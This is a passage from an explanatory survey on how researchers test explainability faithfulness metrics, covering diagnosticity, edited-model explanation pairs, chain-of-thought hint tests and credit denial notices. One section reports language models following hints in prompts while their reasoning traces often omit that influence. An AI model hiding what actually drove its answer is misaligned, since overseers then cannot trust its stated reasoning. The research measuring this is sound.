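When two faithfulness metrics disagree, a researcher can test both on pairs of explanations where one is known to be more faithful. A working metric should give the more faithful one the better score. Such pairs are hard to find because nobody knows a model's real reasoning. So researchers construct them, and the ranking of the metrics depends a good deal on how they do it.

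### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity to measure how often a metric gets such pairs right. If a metric scores the faithful explanation higher in 70 of 100 pairs, its diagnosticity is 0.70, while guessing would give about 0.50. In symbols:

$$D(F) \approx \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbf{1}(u \succ_F v)$$

$Z$ is the set of pairs. In each pair, $u$ is the faithful explanation and $v$ is the unfaithful one. The term in the sum is 1 if metric $F$ scores $u$ better than $v$ and 0 otherwise.

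A tie therefore counts as a failure, which matters for metrics that only output a pass or a fail. Suppose such a metric gives both explanations the same verdict in 60 of 100 pairs and is right in 30 of the other 40. Its diagnosticity is 0.30, which looks worse than guessing, even though the metric was right in three quarters of the pairs where its verdicts differed. Counting each tie as half a success would give 0.60.

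### Random scores as the unfaithful explanations

Chan and colleagues were responding to conflicts like those in the earlier sections. For the film-review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency ranked LIME's explanation last of four, but another metric, the share of words that must be removed before the predicted label changes, ranked it first.

They compared six metrics on two text classifiers and three datasets of film reviews and news. The explanations they treated as faithful came from LIME, two gradient-based methods, and word omission, which scores each word by how far the model's output falls without it. They created the unfaithful explanations by giving each word a random score between 0 and 1.

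Sufficiency and comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity. Two metrics that correlate importance scores with the model's output also did well, but they add or remove words one at a time, which requires running the model many more times. The two worst metrics were based on whether the predicted label changes. One of these removes only the most important word and outputs 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Removing one word from a long review will rarely change the label, so many of its pairs were probably ties, and part of its low score may come from the counting rule.

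A bigger problem with using random scores is that Chan and colleagues can't check that LIME's explanation of a particular review is more faithful than a random one, so they have to assume that the chance of a mislabelled pair is small. They prove that if this chance is below some small value, the error in the estimated diagnosticity is below that value too.

The test is also partly circular. Word omission and comprehensiveness both delete words, so word omission would do better than random scores on comprehensiveness almost by construction, even if deletion is a poor way to find out what a model relies on.

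Random scores are too easy to beat, and no developer has to choose between LIME and random numbers. The edge detector in the study by Tomsett and colleagues was a more realistic baseline.

The same metrics can do badly even on this easy test. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) also used random scores as the unfaithful explanations, with five attribution methods and four text datasets. They tested the normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency proposed by Carton and colleagues. The average diagnosticity was 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency, both worse than guessing.

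It would be surprising if the metrics really favoured random scores that often. Ties may be a cause here too, because the normalised versions treat any rise in the model's score as a fall of zero, so two different explanations can get identical values. Zhao and Aletras use the strict formula and don't report how many pairs tied.

A proposed alternative to deleting whole words is to delete part of each word's representation. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and the soft version of comprehensiveness deletes a share of those numbers that matches the word's importance. A word with importance 0.8 loses about 80% of them. The soft version of sufficiency keeps that share instead. This produces less unnatural inputs than deleting whole words, and it uses the importance scores rather than only their order.

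Diagnosticity rose to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and 0.462 for sufficiency. That is a real improvement, but the first score is barely above guessing and the second is still below it. The test was meant to settle disagreements between metrics, but the soft and ordinary versions of comprehensiveness ranked the attribution methods differently. DeepLIFT's explanations beat random ones more often than any other method's under soft comprehensiveness (0.561), but were second worst of five under the ordinary version (0.372).

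### The same answer for different reasons

Random scores don't work for free-text explanations, since a string of random words isn't an explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead get unfaithful explanations by making two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons.

For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one version of the model learns that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both should answer "No". The explanation "No, Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A metric applied to the first version should score this explanation above the same one with "lawyer" in place of "researcher". The two explanations are about equally fluent and equally false about the real Rihanna, so a metric can't succeed just by rewarding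 plausible text.

They built four tasks this way:

| Task | Question | Facts in one version | Facts in the other | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to what? | Paris is the capital of France | Lyon is the capital of France | France |
| Object counting | How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits? | Grape and kiwifruit are | Countertop and kiwifruit are | 2 |
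| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has 7? | Baldwin has 4 | Baldwin has 3 | No |

In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava made the "edit" by writing the new facts into the prompt and telling the model to use them. They wrote the explanations themselves or generated them from the new facts, because a model's own explanation might not mention the changed fact.

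Four of the tested metrics alter a chain of thought and measure how far the model's probability for its answer falls. The filler-tokens metric replaces the text with dots, early answering cuts it short, and adding mistakes swaps a word for its opposite. For these three, a larger fall counts as a sign of a more faithful explanation. The fourth, paraphrasing, rewords the text but should keep the reasons the same, so a smaller fall is better. CC-SHAP, the self-consistency method of Parcalabescu and Frank, was also tested, on explanations placed before and after the answer. The last metric, simulatability, measures whether an explanation helps a smaller language model predict the answer.

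Unlike Chan and colleagues, they counted a tie as half a success, so 0.5 is the value for guessing even when a metric often ties. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Gemma-2-9B and then for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.893 / 0.828 | 0.810 / 0.561 | 0.843 / 0.630 | 0.585 / 0.682 |
| Early answering | 0.838 / 0.756 | 0.859 / 0.534 | 0.724 / 0.566 | 0.435 / 0.468 |
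| Adding mistakes | 0.427 / 0.534 | 0.639 / 0.590 | 0.579 / 0.614 | 0.402 / 0.542 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.525 / 0.556 | 0.430 / 0.535 | 0.385 / 0.425 | 0.525 / 0.448 |
| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 0.598 / 0.559 | 0.939 / 0.318 | 0.506 / 0.539 | 0.488 / 0.442 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.540 / 0.554 | 0.898 / 0.345 | 0.466 / 0.551 | 0.658 / 0.438 |
| Simulatability | 0.507 / 0.501 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.500 / 0.499 | 0.512 / 0.502 |

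The filler tokens metric did best overall and was the only one to score significantly above 0.5, the level of guessing, on every task with both models. Most of the others usually scored close to 0.5. The multi-hop results are the least precise, because that task has only 200 questions, so chance alone can move a score by about 0.07 in either direction. CC-SHAP's score of 0.658 with Gemma on that task is well outside this range, although Zaman and Srivastava write that only filler tokens beat guessing there.

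Simulatability scores near 0.5 because both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so they should help the smaller model predict it about equally. The metric can't detect a wrong reason for the right answer, at least when it uses the original question. A different question would distinguish the two explanations. Someone who reads that Rihanna is a researcher will predict "No" to "Is Rihanna a lawyer?", and someone who reads the other explanation will predict "Yes". The test by Mayne and colleagues in the previous section therefore avoids this problem, because it used explanations to predict answers to altered questions.

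### Falls in probability and changed answers

Researchers have usually applied the four alteration metrics in a cruder form that records only whether the answer changes. With Qwen, none of the metrics did much better than guessing in that form. The score for filler tokens dropped from 0.828 to 0.500 on fact checking and from 0.682 to 0.495 on multi-hop reasoning. Presumably the altered text usually changed the answer for both explanations or for neither.

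This weakens Zaman and Srivastava's argument from the previous section that many traces that never mention a hint still pass the test with dots. If the changed-answer version of that test can't distinguish a right reason from a wrong one, passing it shows only that the model used the trace in some way.

Other small choices also mattered. Zaman and Srivastava count a rise in the model's probability as evidence against faithfulness, and they warn that ignoring the direction of the change significantly affects the results. Early answering often cuts an explanation off mid-sentence, which could disturb a model for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. When Zaman and Srivastava shortened the explanations at more natural points, the gap between Qwen and Gemma narrowed on three of the four tasks and widened on analogies.

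### Why filler tokens came first

The filler tokens metric may succeed because it subtracts the same number from both explanations' probabilities, which leaves their order unchanged. Suppose the first version of the model gives "No" a probability of 0.95 after the researcher explanation, 0.80 after the lawyer explanation and 0.60 after a row of dots. Replacing the explanations with dots lowers the probability by 0.35 and 0.20 respectively, so the researcher explanation scores higher. It would still score higher if the probability after the dots were 0.30 or 0.75.

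If the dots have the same effect for both explanations, the filler tokens metric just favors whichever explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava replaced each character with three dots, so the number of dots could vary a little with the length of the explanation. They also tried replacing the whole explanation with one set of dots, which makes the two altered texts identical. Diagnosticity stayed about the same on object counting and improved on the other three tasks.

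A model that has just read in its prompt that Rihanna is a researcher will probably be less confident after an explanation that calls her a lawyer. Detecting this is a legitimate way to pass the test. But a model's own explanation won't usually contradict its prompt so openly, and then the difference in confidence could disappear. Results from other versions of the experiment suggest that it does:

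| Filler tokens, Qwen2.5 | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (7B) | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| New facts stored in the model's weights (7B) | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | – |
| Explanations written by the model (7B) | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
| Larger model (72B) | 0.538 | 0.218 | 0.903 | 0.678 |

With explanations written by the model, the average falls from 0.68 to 0.50. Paraphrasing rises from 0.49 to 0.58 and becomes the best metric. Zaman and Srivastava report that the differences between the two kinds of explanation are not statistically significant, but they compare only a few averages, and a change in which metric ranks first is hard to ignore. They also say that the model's own explanations often left out the new facts on analogies and object counting, so it is doubtful which explanation in those pairs was faithful.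 They don't report this problem for fact checking, where filler tokens fell the most.

Results from the larger models also suggest that confidence is driving the scores. On object counting, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen gave 0.942 for filler tokens and 0.117 for paraphrasing, so paraphrasing picked the wrong explanation about 88% of the time. If one explanation makes the model more confident, altering it can cause a larger fall in confidence. A large fall raises an explanation's score on filler tokens and lowers it on paraphrasing, so the two metrics would give opposite rankings for the same reason.

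### When an edit fails or changes too much

All of this assumes that the edits worked. On object counting, a failed edit is easy to miss because the answer is the same whether or not the edit worked. A model instructed to treat the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture might instead count the grape and the kiwifruit and still answer 2. The explanation labelled faithful would then be the unfaithful one, and a good metric would lose a point for ranking the pair correctly.

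If a share $e$ of the pairs have their labels reversed like this, and the metric is equally accurate on all pairs, its measured diagnosticity is:

$$D_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)\,D + e\,(1-D)$$

If a metric's true diagnosticity is 0.90 and 20% of the labels are reversed, its measured diagnosticity is 0.74. With half the labels reversed, every metric scores 0.50, and with more than half reversed, better metrics score lower.

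Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The faithful explanation should have lower perplexity than the unfaithful one. This held for nearly all fact-checking pairs and for fewer of the multi-hop reasoning and object-counting pairs. It held for less than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the models had already learned the real capitals too well. Zaman and Srivastava therefore call the main analogy results unreliable, so neither CC-SHAP's 0.318 with Qwen nor its 0.939 with Gemma is evidence for or against the metric.

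Another weakness of the analogy pairs is that one explanation always mentions capitals and the other always mentions cities. The roles can't be swapped, because Paris is a city in France in both versions. A metric that reacted only to the wording could therefore score close to 0 or close to 1, which might be why the scores on this task are so extreme.

The perplexity check is also lenient, because an explanation that repeats the new fact from the prompt will have low perplexity even if the model ignored that fact when it chose its answer.

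Storing the new facts in the model's weights avoids that problem but introduces others. Zaman and Srivastava did this with MEMIT, which finds and changes the parts of the network where a fact seems to be stored. By the perplexity check, the edits became more reliable on analogies and object counting, and much less reliable on fact checking. Failed edits could explain why the score for filler tokens dropped to 0.498 on fact checking, but not why it dropped from 0.630 to 0.496 on object counting, where the edits had become more reliable.

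An edit can also change more than intended. Telling a model that Lyon is the capital of France might make it less sure that Paris is in France, and then neither explanation would describe its reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava guard against this by restating in both versions that Paris is a French city. In the multi-hop task, they also change any facts that depend on the edited one. But nobody can list everything a model might infer from a new fact, so some uncertainty about the labels remains.

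The method can only test metrics that can score an explanation supplied from outside. This excludes metrics that change the question and have the model write a new explanation. It also excludes the hint test, which judges the trace that the model itself writes after seeing the hint.

### Ranking two models whose openness differs

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tested their metrics on whole models instead of pairs of explanations. For Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, they kept the questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. By this criterion, 89.4% of Qwen's traces and 54.3% of DeepSeek's were faithful. A good metric should therefore rank Qwen higher without using the judges' labels.

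These metrics assume that information should flow from the prompt to the answer only through the trace. One metric measures how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after seeing only the trace, and lower uncertainty is better.

Another, KL-Nec, measures whether the model needs its trace. It compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the trace, where $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $a$ a possible answer:

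$$\text{KL-Nec} = \sum_a p(a \mid P, C)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid P, C)}{p(a \mid P)}$$

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.9 with the trace and 0.6 without it. KL-Nec is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. A higher value is meant to be better because the trace made more difference. A companion metric, KL-DE, hides the prompt instead of the trace, and a lower value is better.

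The gradient metrics measure how sensitive the answer is to each token, then add up the results separately for the prompt, the trace and the answer. If the totals are 20, 70 and 10, the trace's share is 0.70 and the prompt's is 0.20. A large share for the trace and a small one for the prompt are good signs.

The uncertainty metric and both gradient shares correctly ranked Qwen higher. KL-Nec ranked it lower, and the difference was significant. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec alone can't reliably show which model is more faithful. They also found that KL-DE depended heavily on how certain the model was of its answer, so they used the gradient metrics as their main measures in the rest of their work, where they train models to reason more openly.

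KL-Nec may be working correctly despite the inverted result. When the prompt contains a hint, a model can follow it without writing any reasoning. A trace that admits to following the professor would then be honest but unnecessary, and hiding it would change little. If Qwen behaved this way more often than DeepSeek, a correct measure of necessity would rank Qwen lower. The judges assessed only openness, which is a different property from necessity. However, the trace's share of the gradients is also supposed to measure necessity, and it gave the opposite ranking, which weakens this explanation.

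The successes also need some caution, because with only two models, a metric that measured nothing relevant would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. Three metrics ranked them correctly, but the two gradient shares are almost the same test, since a larger share for the trace usually leaves a smaller one for the prompt. The strong statistical significance shows that the models differ on these metrics, but not that they differ because one is more faithful.

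Trace length is an alternative explanation, because the gradient metrics add up sensitivity over all tokens. In the example above, doubling the length of the trace without changing the average sensitivity of its tokens would raise its share from 0.70 to 0.82. If Qwen wrote longer traces, it could have scored higher for that reason.

The criterion is also disputed. Zaman and Srivastava deny that leaving out a hint makes a trace unfaithful, and Young's classifiers gave very different rates for the same traces. A gap of 35 points, judged by four models, probably reflects a real difference in how often the two models mention hints, but it is weaker ground truth than a fact the researchers planted themselves.

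### Random networks and deliberate disturbances

A different kind of control uses an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to automatic descriptions of a language model's internal features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few inputs. Another language model then describes each feature, and the description is scored on how well it predicts which texts activate the feature. Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained networks and networks with random weights.

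A description of a random network, such as "active on the word *dog*", could be accurate, because random weights still pass on information about which word the network is reading. But if an untrained network gets about the same average score as a trained one, a high average can't be evidence that the descriptions capture what the model learned in training.

MetaQuantus, a framework that Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) presented in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, needs no known-correct explanations, so it can be used where nobody can construct a faithful one. It makes small changes to the input or the model, which should leave a metric's results about the same, and disruptive changes, which should clearly alter them. Like the reliability tests of Tomsett and colleagues, it can expose an unreliable metric but can't show that a reliable one measures faithfulness.

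### From clear cases to close ones

If a metric fails on clear cases, and ties or failed edits don't explain the failure, the metric is suspect. Passing is much weaker evidence that a metric is reliable, because the comparisons that matter in practice are between two reasonably good explanations.

Suppose a metric's scores have random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If real explanations score 0.20 higher than random ones on average, the metric will rank more than 99% of those pairs correctly. If one good method is only 0.01 better than another, it will rank about 56% of pairs correctly. A diagnosticity near 1 on pairs of real and random explanations is therefore very weak evidence that the metric can tell two good methods apart.

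Averaging over thousands of inputs would fix this if the errors were purely random, but not if the metric consistently scored one method too high for an irrelevant reason, as region perturbation may do with occlusion. Random explanations can't reveal such a bias, because they don't resemble the output of any method.

Explanations with a controlled amount of damage, like those that Barr and colleagues shuffled among the inputs, make a more realistic test, because ranking 10% damage above 20% is harder than ranking a real explanation above random numbers. But two real attribution methods seldom differ only in the amount of damage. They make different kinds of errors, and someone has to decide which kind is worse.

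## Choosing a metric from what the explanation claims: credit denial notices

The purpose of an explanation determines which errors in it matter most. Shanklin and colleagues want researchers to choose faithfulness metrics accordingly. They rewrite existing metrics in a common form that shows which claim about the model each one tests, then apply the idea to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit.

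### Three parts of a faithfulness metric

To build a metric that runs a fixed model on altered inputs, a researcher has to decide:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results into one number

In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is:

$$\text{faithfulness}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{x' \sim \nu}\left[\ell(x, x')\right]$$

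Here $\nu$ is the distribution of altered inputs $x'$, $\ell$ is the rule for judging the model's response, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the judgements, usually by averaging them. The explanation has to affect $\nu$ or $\ell$, because otherwise every explanation would get the same value.

For infidelity, the altered inputs are $x' = x - I$, where $I$ is a random change, and the rule is:

$$\ell(x, x') = -\left(s(x) - s(x') - \phi^{\top}(x - x')\right)^2$$

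The attribution $\phi$ gives a predicted change in the score, and the minus sign makes higher values better. Comprehensiveness uses only one altered input, $x^{\setminus R}$, and the rule $s(x) - s(x')$. The rationale determines the altered input but doesn't change the rule.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations, and sorted them into three groups:

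| Group | What should happen if the explanation is faithful | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Attribution scores predict changes in the model's score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Altering the named features changes the model's score | Comprehensiveness, average fall over successive removals, prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support | Keeping the named features, or altering only the others, preserves the model's score | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

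Metrics in the same group can still disagree. Suppose altering the named features raises the model's score from 0.6 to 0.9. Comprehensiveness would be −0.3, a bad result, because it is positive only when the score falls. The prediction gap on important features would be 0.3, a good result, because it measures the size of the change in either direction.

### Different claims, rival ideas or plain error

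Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why metrics disagree. Researchers may have rival ideas of faithfulness. For example, one idea might require the model's internal calculation to run through the named features, while another requires only that removing them lowers the score. Researchers may instead share an idea of faithfulness but define its requirements differently, or agree on the requirements but measure them with different errors.

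Shanklin and colleagues attribute most of the differences among the eight metrics to the different ways they make one requirement precise. All eight judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so they seem to share a standard of accuracy. The common form reproduces each metric's ranking exactly, and the researchers take this to mean that the metrics define different quantities rather than measuring one quantity with different errors.

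They also argue, without relying on the common form, that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and that attributions and rationales don't come with one. A rationale, for instance, could be meant as necessary for the output or as sufficient for it, as in the three-word review.

This last argument is convincing, but the argument about a shared standard is partly circular. The common form includes only metrics that evaluate an explanation using the model's scores, so they share that standard by definition. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model.

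It also leaves out part of what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by faithfulness. They want an explanation to reflect the model's true reasoning process, whereas Shanklin and colleagues ask only that it reflect the model's behaviour. One model might find the larger of two numbers by comparing them, while another calculates (a + b + |a − b|)/2. Their outputs would always be identical, so no metric in the common form could show that an explanation describes one model's calculation and not the other's.

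Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on three assumptions to connect behaviour with reasoning. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, which is false for the two models above. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that parts of the input contribute independently, which is false for the dog detector that needs only one of two ears. Jacovi and Goldberg left evaluating these assumptions to later work. Rival ideas of faithfulness therefore seem to matter more than Shanklin and colleagues allow, at least outside their eight metrics.

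The two papers agree on other points. Jacovi and Goldberg describe heat maps as claims about which parts of the input matter more. In a later paper quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They expect every explanation to fail on some inputs because it simplifies the model, so they ask for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. The common form grades explanations but doesn't set a grade that is good enough.

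The argument against measurement error is the weakest. An exact formula for what a bathroom scale displays wouldn't show that the scale is accurate. In the common form, one deletion test uses average colours and another uses random colours. The two compare different inputs but don't necessarily test different claims, because few people would take a heat map to mean that the score would fall if certain pixels turned a random colour. A test has gone wrong if the score falls because the altered image looks strange.

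Shanklin and colleagues concede that the choice of replacement could be part of the claim in one setting and a source of error in another. It can be part of the claim in lending, because a lender can compare an applicant with someone it would approve.

### What US lenders have to disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues Regulation B, gives the example of a lender that tells a consumer it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. That counts as a denial, so the lender must follow the notice rules.

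The reasons must be specific. Under the regulation, as quoted in a BankersOnline forum post, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official interpretation adds that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and that a lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues read this as a legal requirement of faithfulness.

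Lenders still don't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to select the reasons. In the official interpretation's two examples, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people at or slightly above the passing score or for all applicants. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) legally protects lenders that follow the official interpretation in good faith, so they have a good reason to use one of these methods.

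The notices have two main purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals, and it wanted applicants to be able to improve their records or correct errors. An unfaithful notice could defeat both purposes, since a lender could give a harmless reason for a refusal based on a protected characteristic.

Recent changes have left the duty to give reasons intact. The CFPB stated in 2022 that the duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the law and the official interpretation remain. On April 22, 2026, it published a final rule, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns the notices. The rule removes the "effects test", which treated some practices as discriminatory because of their results, narrows the ban on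 discouraging applicants, and sets new conditions for special-purpose credit programmes.

NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that removing the effects test contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. The change probably matters little for the notices, because their antidiscrimination purpose mainly concerned deliberate unequal treatment, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, and that remains illegal.

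### How the Wells Fargo procedure selects reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
2. Group closely related features into factors, such as several measures of late payment.
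3. Find the difference between the applicant's and the reference's log-odds of default, which is ln(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted default probability p.
4. Divide this difference among the factors using Shapley values, with the reference's values in place of absent factors.
5. State the factors with the largest contributions as the reasons.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated it with a neural network trained on 40,000 simulated customers. In their example, the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default probability above 25%. The contributions for two refused applicants were:

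| Factor | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Credit utilisation | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.476 |

The grouping affects which reasons the applicant sees. Without it, the riskier applicant's two largest contributions would be 1.850 for the number of accounts 30 days late and 1.712 for the amount past due, ahead of credit age at 1.565. A notice limited to two reasons would effectively cite late payments twice and leave out credit age.

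Grouping also avoids creating some impossible applicants. Credit utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing it alone creates a record that nobody could have. Nair and colleagues warn that the model may be unreliable on such mixed profiles, a problem similar to the one caused by the strange images in deletion tests.

However, a group may be too vague for a notice. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that a large contribution from revolving credit, such as credit cards, doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. (Sudjianto was also a member of the Wells Fargo team.)

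To examine the procedure's choices, Shanklin and colleagues express it as a faithfulness metric. Let $N$ be the $k$ factors named in a notice, $D$ a random set of factors changed to the reference's values, and $s$ the log-odds of default:

$$\text{faithfulness}(N) = \text{corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right)$$

A notice scores well if risk falls more when $D$ contains more of its factors. Shanklin and colleagues weight the sets so that this metric ranks notices of the same length by the average Shapley contribution of their factors. The procedure's own notice therefore always ranks first, so a top score is not evidence that the procedure is right. The formula is useful because it shows which choices a lender would have to defend, including the reference and the treatment of factors that act together.

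### Two approved profiles and two different reasons

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the lender's standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and the first method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who only just passed. This comparison also tells applicants more about where they fell short than a comparison with an excellent customer would. The legal argument is weaker than the other two, because the interpretation's other method compares the applicant with all applicants.

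The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the approval limit, but the demonstration used one with a default risk of only 1.6%. The applicant's risk was 29.4%, just over the 25% limit. Their log-odds of default were 3.24 above the reference's but only 0.22 above the limit, so about 93% of the difference lies between the reference and someone who would just pass. The contributions therefore mostly explain why the applicant is riskier than an excellent customer.

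Nair and colleagues also considered using the closest passing profile as the reference, which would show the applicant the smallest change needed to pass. They worried that the lender can only estimate the boundary from data, and that it would be hard to explain to customers why each had a different reference.

Even among people who only just pass, the choice of reference can change the stated reason. Suppose a lender's risk score is 2 points per late account plus 0.04 points per percentage point of utilisation, and the lender refuses anyone above 4:

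| Person | Late accounts | Utilisation | Score | Applicant's extra points from late accounts | Applicant's extra points from utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 1 | 80% | 5.2 | – | – |
| Approved person A | 0 | 90% | 3.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Approved person B | 1 | 40% | 3.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

Both approved people, A and B, have the same score, just under the limit. Compared with A, the applicant's main problem is the late account, and compared with B, it is utilisation. Both reasons describe the model accurately.

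Aiming to help applicants doesn't determine which comparison to use either. If the late account is a mistake, the comparison with A will prompt the applicant to dispute it, and removing it would lower the score to 3.2. If the account is genuine, the comparison with B is more helpful, because the applicant can pay down debt but can't undo a late payment.

Sudjianto and Burakov found that such changes were common in simulated credit data. In each of five datasets, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or by similarity to the applicant. Switching between these two methods changed the main reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the randomly chosen people, changed it for only about 7%.

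One applicant, chosen because the change was especially large, had an account at least 90 days late and used 53% of their revolving credit. Late payments contributed 1.87 and revolving credit −0.07 against the random references. The similar references all had late accounts too, but used only 27% of their revolving credit on average. Revolving credit contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61 against these references.

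The random references also made the applicant's credit history of more than 24 years count against them, by 0.40. Sudjianto and Burakov built their simulation so that a short history lowers risk when utilisation is high. A notice that gave this long history as a reason for denial would be faithful to the model but would probably baffle the applicant.

The 32% figure may not apply to real lenders, because it comes from simulated records and one type of model. But both sets of references consisted of people who had only just passed, so a rule requiring references to be near the approval standard would not have determined which set to use.

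### Factors that matter only together

The case for Shapley values is less clear when factors act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high utilisation. Together these raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has an effect alone. The applicant also has late payments, which add 3, and recent inquiries, which add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries.

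But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either stated reason would. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Other ways of scoring the possible notices give different answers:

| Two stated reasons | Total Shapley contribution | Total effect of correcting each one alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
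|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Late payments and credit history | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Shapley values and sufficiency both favour late payments and inquiries, because these two add the most risk without the other factors. Comprehensiveness favours late payments paired with either credit history or utilisation, since correcting both factors in either pair would lower the risk most. Adding up the effects of correcting each factor alone favours credit history and utilisation, but this counts the same 4 points twice.

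Single corrections can also miss a reason. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Shanklin and colleagues use this case to show that the effects of single corrections can't simply replace Shapley values.

The notice names factors without giving their contributions, which rules out metrics such as infidelity that test exact numbers. But the rules don't specify how to divide a joint effect when deciding which reasons are "principal". A lender that uses Shapley values has to argue that the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of the difference from the reference, and Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the rules that requires this reading.

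Comprehensiveness seems the better guide for helping applicants improve their records, because it measures how much the risk would fall if they corrected everything the notice names. It is less suitable for finding errors, because in this example the notices that score highest on it name either credit history or utilisation but not both. An applicant with a mistake in the omitted one would have no reason to look for it.

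## How to compare explanation methods when metrics disagree

A stated purpose can rule out some metrics, but those that remain may still conflict, as they did for the credit notices. Researchers have proposed several ways to compare explanation methods in such cases, and each solves one problem but leaves others open.

### Reporting many metrics and settings

If researchers report several metrics, they can't publish only the one on which their favourite method wins. But every metric also has settings, and researchers still have a lot of freedom to choose ones that favour that method.

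*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) scored three attribution methods with a deletion test on four image datasets. It tried 18 combinations of settings based on common choices in published work, such as how many pixels to remove at each step and what to replace them with. On handwritten digits, LRP ranked last of the three when pixels were replaced with random noise (25.2, where lower is better) and first when they were blurred instead (19.3). On a set of chest X-rays, each method ranked first under at least one combination of settings.

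Publishing the results for all 18 combinations would reveal this, but it takes far more computing, and the researcher still decides which settings to include.

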